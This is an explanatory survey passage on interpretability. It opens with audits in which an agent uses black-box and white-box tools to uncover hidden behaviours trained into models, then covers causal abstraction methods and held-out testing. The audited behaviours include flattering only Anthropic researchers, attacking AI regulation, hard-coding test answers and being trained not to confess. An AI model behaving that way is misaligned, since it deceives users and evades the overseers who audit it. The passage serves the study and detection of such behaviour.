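Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools read or change its activations. The most successful tools were black-box ones in which a second language model wrote many varied prompts. These are some of the overall results:

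| Tool | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a conversation, with many prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with many prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with chat alone, so much of the gain came from trying many prompts automatically. The gains also came mostly from models that had learned their behaviour from documents. On models trained with example conversations and the stricter method of discouraging confession, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

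SAEs gave little benefit for any type of model. The SAE tool ran 50 general questions through the model and listed the most active features at each token. Another language model then removed tokens whose features did not seem to share a theme. This design may have put SAEs at a disadvantage, because general questions are unlikely to activate features for behaviours that appear only in particular situations. One model, for example, gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treated everyone else normally, and no white-box tool helped the agent find this behaviour.

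In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, the agent did identify the behaviour when it used a black-box tool, in 15 of 16 investigations of one version and 14 of 16 of another. The tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the model often produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies.

SAEs helped in one case, where a model criticised proposals to regulate AI when a user asked about specific legislation. The agent noticed this in only one of 16 investigations with chat alone, but in eight with the SAE tool. The SAE had no label for the hidden behaviour, but the tool listed features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy.

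Other tools did better on the same model. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, led to success in 14 investigations, and two of the black-box tools led to success in 15. Sheshadri and colleagues had also used this model, along with 11 others, to develop their tools, so the results on it are weaker evidence of how the SAE tool would perform on a new model.

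The agent could find a relevant feature and still fail to form the right hypothesis. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE tool listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but did not check whether the model wrote programs that merely returned the expected test results. It also misread black-box evidence. Summaries of one model's conversations described how it grew more and more enthusiastic, but the agent mistook this for flattery.

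Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for this difference between what a tool reveals and what the agent achieves. They think it may narrow as agents improve, so the poor results for SAEs partly reflect the agent's limitations. Steering models towards honesty also often produced false confessions of faults, and the agent wasted time on them.

In these audits, unlike in the work on Othello, permutations and addition, an investigator can succeed by describing what a model does without explaining how, which favours black-box tools. The hidden behaviours also came from narrow additional training, which can leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations. Problems that develop gradually during ordinary training may be harder to find with any of these tools.

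## Can the causal model be discovered instead of assumed?

In the Othello and permutation studies, researchers improved on an earlier explanation by trying different labels or looking at individual neurons. Newer methods try to make this process more systematic. Some start from an incomplete hypothesis and use its failures to improve it, while others try to learn the relevant variables or groups from the network's activity.

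### Splitting the inputs by where a hypothesis works

An IIA of 78% could mean that a hypothesis is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is right for most inputs and wrong for the rest. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose a four-step method for telling these cases apart:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Choose a variable and find a site where its IIA is above chance but not perfect, for example with DAS.
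3. Compare the inputs in pairs. Two inputs are compatible if exchanging the variable between them has the predicted effect in both directions. Look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are compatible. This group is the "target bucket", and the remaining inputs form another bucket.
4. Train a classifier to predict an input's bucket from its features, and test it on new inputs.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) had already used the pairwise comparison on sets of 1,000 examples to find the largest subset on which a hypothesis held. The newer method also uses the split to work out what the hypothesis lacks.

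Suppose a network outputs 1 if at least one of two variables, a and b, is 1. A researcher thinks that a site holds the final answer, but it actually holds only a, which later layers combine with b. If the base is a = 0, b = 1 and the source is a = 0, b = 0, the researcher expects the source's answer, 0. The network receives a = 0 from the source but still has b = 1 from the base, so it outputs 1 and the swap fails. The table shows which inputs are compatible:

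| | a = 0, b = 0 | a = 1, b = 0 | a = 0, b = 1 | a = 1, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 0 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| a = 1, b = 0 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| a = 0, b = 1 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| a = 1, b = 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a = 1 in half of the inputs and, independently, b = 1 in a quarter of them, the IIA is 81%. The largest fully compatible group is the 75% of inputs with b = 0. The remaining inputs all have b = 1, so the split reveals the variable that the hypothesis left out. But if b were 1 in half of the inputs, those with a = 1 would form an equally large compatible group, and a search that found that group first would not identify b.

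Li, Tan and colleagues tested the method on a version of GPT-2 Small that they had trained to judge sequences of six tokens by the formula

answer = (p and q) or r

Here p means that the third and fifth tokens differ, q that the first and sixth differ, and r that the second and fourth match. Each is true half the time. The starting hypothesis contained only the final answer, and DAS found a site where its IIA was about 78%. This is close to the 81% in the small example, which has the same structure if r replaces a and "p and q" replaces b. The two buckets did differ in whether p and q were both true.

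The researchers then added "p and q" to the hypothesis as a variable. DAS located it almost perfectly at one site and less well at an earlier one. Splitting the inputs again at the earlier site produced a target bucket in which p was always false, which suggested that the new variable had parts of its own. Starting from the answer and repeating the method recovered the whole formula. The results also favoured this formula over "(p or r) and (q or r)", which always gives the same answer.

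Li, Tan and colleagues describe this as recovering the hypothesis from scratch, but they already knew the formula and had labelled the inputs with p, q and r, which made it easy to recognise what separated the buckets. A classifier that used SAE features instead of these labels made mostly the same predictions, so the split did not depend on the labels. For an unfamiliar task, however, someone would still have to work out what the inputs in a bucket have in common.

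They also applied the method to Gemma-2 2B, which read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered who had filled a particular container. The hypothesis was that the model finds the position of the right statement and uses it to look up the person. Only 24% of the pairs were compatible. The target bucket mainly contained questions about the first three statements and the last one, a pattern that earlier researchers had found by inspecting each position. New prompts that a classifier picked for this bucket by position had an IIA of 90%, and those picked by a classifier based on SAE features had an IIA of 98%.

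A high score within a bucket can be misleading. Li, Tan and colleagues used a version of DAS trained to change a city's language without changing its other attributes. Its overall IIA was only 14%, but about 98% within a bucket of English-speaking cities and within another of Spanish-speaking ones. Copying the language from one English-speaking city to another should leave the answer unchanged, so a swap with no effect would also count as correct. The failures between languages are more informative. Li, Tan and colleagues conclude from them that the subspace separates a few large groups of cities but does not represent language in general.

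### Combining partial causal models

A network may also use different variables for different inputs. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers between 1 and 10. They wrote seven candidate causal models by hand. Three each stored one of the numbers, three each stored the sum of a pair, and one stored the complete sum.

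DAS could locate each number separately in the early layers, but only the complete sum in the last layer. In the layers between, several candidates were partly right. Of the sums of two numbers, the sum of the first two was the best candidate, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right. When it processes the second number, it can use the first but not the third.

The combined causal model assigns each input either to one of the candidate models or to a model with no intermediate variables. The latter describes nothing inside the network, so it cannot fail an interchange intervention. A researcher can therefore raise the IIA by leaving more inputs unexplained. To account for this, Pîslar and colleagues report how many inputs a combination explains at each level of IIA. On the addition task and a logic task, combinations explained more inputs than single models at every level.

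A combination of candidates should fit somewhat better than any single candidate, because it can assign each input to the candidate that fits it best. The combination is more convincing if the researcher can predict which candidate will fit a new input. It cannot contain a variable that is missing from all the candidates.

### Finding a concept from its description

HyperDAS, the method Geiger mentioned in his talk, searches for where a language model represents a variable that the researcher can describe. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) train a second network that takes a description, such as "the country of a city", and the language model's internal states on two prompts. This network selects which tokens to pair and which subspace to exchange between them. With "Vienna is in" as the base prompt and "I love Paris" as the source, it selects the last token of "Vienna" and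 the token "Paris". Exchanging the selected subspace makes the language model answer "France".

On RAVEL's facts about cities, Nobel laureates, occupations, objects and verbs, HyperDAS scored 84.7% in Llama 3 8B, compared with 76.0% for a version of DAS that always intervenes on the last token of a name. The score gives equal weight to changing the target attribute and leaving the others unchanged. A single HyperDAS network trained on all five categories scored 80.7%.

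The second network can learn to pass the test without finding the concept. Suppose the description specifies a city's latitude but the base prompt is a question about its country. The answer should then stay the same, and HyperDAS learned to recognise such mismatches and not intervene. Sun and colleagues prevented this by hiding the part of the prompt that names the attribute. They also had to penalise solutions that copied a single source token into many base tokens, because these did well during training but failed when each token could have at most one partner. When the penalty was too strong, HyperDAS blended the states of many tokens instead, which also failed.

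The tokens that HyperDAS chooses also cast doubt on whether it finds where the model stores an attribute. For city names with three tokens, it usually read the attribute from the last token of the source name but wrote it to the second-last token of the base name. One would expect the storage location to be the same in both. When Sun and colleagues trained HyperDAS to treat the two prompts alike, its score fell to 76.9%, barely above the fixed-token method, and the version trained on all five subjects fell to 54.8%. The stricter version may simply be harder to train, but these results suggest that much of HyperDAS's advantage comes from finding effective places to intervene, which need not be where the model stores the concept.

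### Learning the variables from the activations

*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* goes further and tries to learn the variables themselves. It assumes that groups of neurons influence later neurons through a small number of hidden variables, called factors. The method learns which neurons determine each factor and which neurons each factor affects.

In the following example, a 1 means that the neuron in that row influences the neuron in that column:

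| | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Two factors can account for all of these connections. Neurons 1 and 2 determine factor F, which affects neurons 4 and 5. Neurons 2 and 3 determine factor G, which affects neurons 5 and 6.

Neuron 1 acts only through F, so its row shows exactly which neurons F affects. Neuron 4 depends only on F, so its column shows exactly which neurons determine F. Such neurons are called anchors, and neurons 3 and 6 are the anchors for G. The paper proves that if every factor has both kinds of anchor, there is only one way to divide the connections among the given number of factors, apart from the order of the factors.

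The values of the factors are less certain. Any reversible relabelling of a factor's values fits the data equally well, as long as the rest of the causal model changes to match. If each factor is a weighted sum of neurons plus a constant, two solutions can differ only in scale and zero point, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Training searches for the factors that best predict the neurons:

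maximise the average of Σⱼ log p(xⱼ | factors that affect j)

Here xⱼ is the activation of neuron j, and p is a bell-shaped distribution around the value that the factors predict. The sum leaves out any neuron whose value the researcher has set by intervention. In any solution, the neurons that determine a factor must lie in earlier layers than those it affects, every factor must have its anchors, and the total number of connections must stay below a limit. Another theorem shows that if the learned rules are smooth enough, a better score on this objective guarantees a smaller error in the causal abstraction.

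The researchers first tested the method on simulated systems with 16 to 128 variables and three to eight factors, using data from both ordinary runs and interventions. In settings where the theory allows the learned factors to differ from the true ones only in scale and starting point, the average correlation between them was 0.83. This is less impressive than it sounds because, in one set of these tests, deliberately mixing the factors together still gave correlations of 0.58 to 0.70, compared with 0.73 to 0.93 without the mixing. When all the relationships were non-linear, the average correlation was 0.63. The theory predicts a lower value here because it allows any reversible relabelling. A measure that also detects curved relationships gave 0.70 to 0.79.

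They then trained five small networks to judge whether a number below one million is divisible by 6. A person might check whether the number is even and whether its digits add up to a multiple of 3. The researchers ran the method on each network's 96 hidden neurons, asked for three factors, and compared the factors with the concepts a person would use. On the measure that allows for curved relationships, the average match was 0.72, compared with 0.07 for irrelevant concepts such as divisibility by 7. One factor tracked whether the number was even, with a correlation of 0.80, but the match for divisibility by 3 was only 0.32.

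Irrelevant concepts such as divisibility by 7 are an easy comparison, because a factor can match the task better than they do without being a step in the network's computation. The low match for divisibility by 3 is also ambiguous, since the network might use a shortcut that works only for numbers below one million. The researchers suggest changing the factors to test whether a network's behaviour changes as predicted, but they have not yet done this.

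The anchor assumption may also be hard to satisfy in a language model, where one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. It requires only one exclusive neuron per factor on each side, which is milder than requiring every neuron to belong to a single concept, but it is an open question whether real models have even that many.

### Grouping answers by meaning and mechanism

Most searches for a circuit begin with a prompt and a chosen answer. In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) instead sample 500 answers to each prompt from a model and look for groups among them. They use an embedding model to represent each answer's meaning as a vector. They also estimate how much each transcoder feature active on the prompt contributed to the answer, by multiplying the feature's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that feature.

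Their method minimises

L = H + β · (γ · D_meaning + (1 − γ) · D_mechanism)

H is the entropy of the group sizes, which is lower when there are fewer groups or when most answers fall into a few of them. The two D terms measure how much the answers within a group differ in meaning and in mechanism. Raising β produces more, finer groups, and γ sets how heavily meaning is weighted relative to mechanism.

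Qwen3-8B named many different artists when asked "Who sang the song 'If god was one of us?'" With a low β, the method found three groups that differed mainly in style, with widely varying artists within each group. In one group, the model named a solo singer and put the song title in bold. In another, it named a band and described its members. Someone who had traced the circuit for one particular name could easily have missed this pattern.

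To test the groups, Cho and colleagues took the strongest features of a typical answer from each group and strengthened or weakened them. The correlation between the size of this change and the model's preference for the group was 0.21 to 0.39, depending on the settings. It was 0.12 to 0.23 when they used a randomly chosen answer from the same group, and about zero for groups based only on meaning. Some effect is expected, because the method picks features estimated to favour the typical answer. The effect also extended to other answers, which is more informative. In one example, strengthening the features made the model favour three held-out answers that were worded differently.

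The result is a list of groups and their associated features, without rules that connect them into an algorithm. Cho and colleagues propose using this list to decide which circuits to trace. They also warn that features other than the ones they find might work too.

Each of these methods still depends on choices that the researcher makes:

| Method | What it finds | What the researcher supplies |
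|---|---|---|
| Bucketing | A split that suggests a missing variable | The task, a starting variable and site, and an interpretation of the split |
| Combined causal models | Which candidate fits which inputs | Every candidate |
| HyperDAS | Tokens and a subspace for a concept | A description, the correct answer after each swap, the layer and the size of the subspace |
| Unsupervised causal abstraction | Factors and their connections | The number of factors, the form of their equations, the limit on connections and the names |
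| Grouping by meaning and mechanism | Groups of answers and their features | The prompts, the meaning model, the transcoder, β, γ and the names |

### Are causal variables a matter of judgement?

These choices are central to an objection that applies to all causal analysis. A causal model requires well-defined variables, and the mathematics of causation doesn't provide them. For example, we can't clearly answer whether obesity causes death until someone specifies how a person's weight would change, since illness, diet and surgery could have different effects. "Helpfulness" in a language model is similarly vague. It could mean fulfilling the user's request, or fulfilling it without creating legal risk for the company that runs the model.

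On this view, unsupervised methods still depend on human judgement, but at a different stage. Someone chooses which numbers to analyse and what structure to impose on them, and usually judges those choices by whether the results look right. Supporters of the objection would keep causal analysis, but they recommend writing down in plain language what each variable means, having people check many examples by hand, and publishing the procedure so that others can dispute it.

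The theorem about anchors answers part of this objection. Once two researchers agree on the neurons, the number of factors and the anchor assumption, the connections determine the factors, whatever either researcher thinks about divisibility or grammar. But the theorem does not justify those assumptions. Someone who started from directions in the activation space instead of neurons could get a different set of factors, and each set would be unique under its own assumptions. Restricting DAS to linear maps is the same kind of choice, as the dilemma of non-linear maps showed.

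The theorem on relabelling supports the objection in one respect. In Nanda and colleagues' example of a neuron that holds a squared distance, the distance and its square determine each other, so the two descriptions predict the same result for every intervention on the network, and the choice between them depends on which is more convenient.

People choose which variables to propose, but experiments can still show that some of them are wrong for a particular network. In Othello-GPT, linear probes recovered "mine" and "yours" far better than the equally reasonable labels black and white. In the small example with a and b, the hypothesis that the site holds the final answer makes false predictions. The objection is strongest when several definitions pass the same tests, and weakest when they predict different outputs.

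### Exploring first and testing on new data

Researchers can combine unsupervised exploration with a supervised test by using separate inputs for each. They first set aside some inputs for the test and do not look at them. On the rest, they can train SAEs, split inputs into buckets and try as many ideas as they like. They then write down one causal model, the site, the kind of alignment map and the score that would count as success. If the map needs training, they train it on the inputs they have already used. They then run the interventions on the inputs they set aside.

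A simple calculation shows why the last step needs new data. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 features on 20 swaps, and none of the features has anything to do with the variable. Each swap has a 50% chance of giving the predicted output anyway. The probability that a particular feature gets at least 17 of the 20 right is

(1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.0013

If the features' results are independent, there is a 72% chance that at least one of the 1,000 will get 17 or more of the 20 swaps right. The researcher could then report an IIA of 85% or more for a meaningless feature. Testing it on the same 20 swaps would give the same score. On 20 new swaps, it would get about ten right on average, and its chance of reaching 17 would again be 0.13%.

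Bucketing carries a similar risk because it removes the inputs on which a hypothesis fails. Reporting the IIA for the remaining inputs as a new test would be circular, since the method selected them for high IIA. Li, Tan and colleagues reduce this problem by training the classifier on 80% of the inputs and testing it on the other 20%. In the test with ten statements, the classifier had to predict where the hypothesis would hold before anyone knew the results of the new swaps.

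As with the non-linear maps, an ordinary held-out test may not be enough. The test should also vary the names or wording in the new inputs and include swaps for which rival causal models predict different results.

If the hypothesis fails and the researcher uses the test results to revise it, the new version needs a new set of test inputs. Researchers can usually get one easily for a language model by generating more prompts, but they can't for the XOR networks, which have only four possible inputs.
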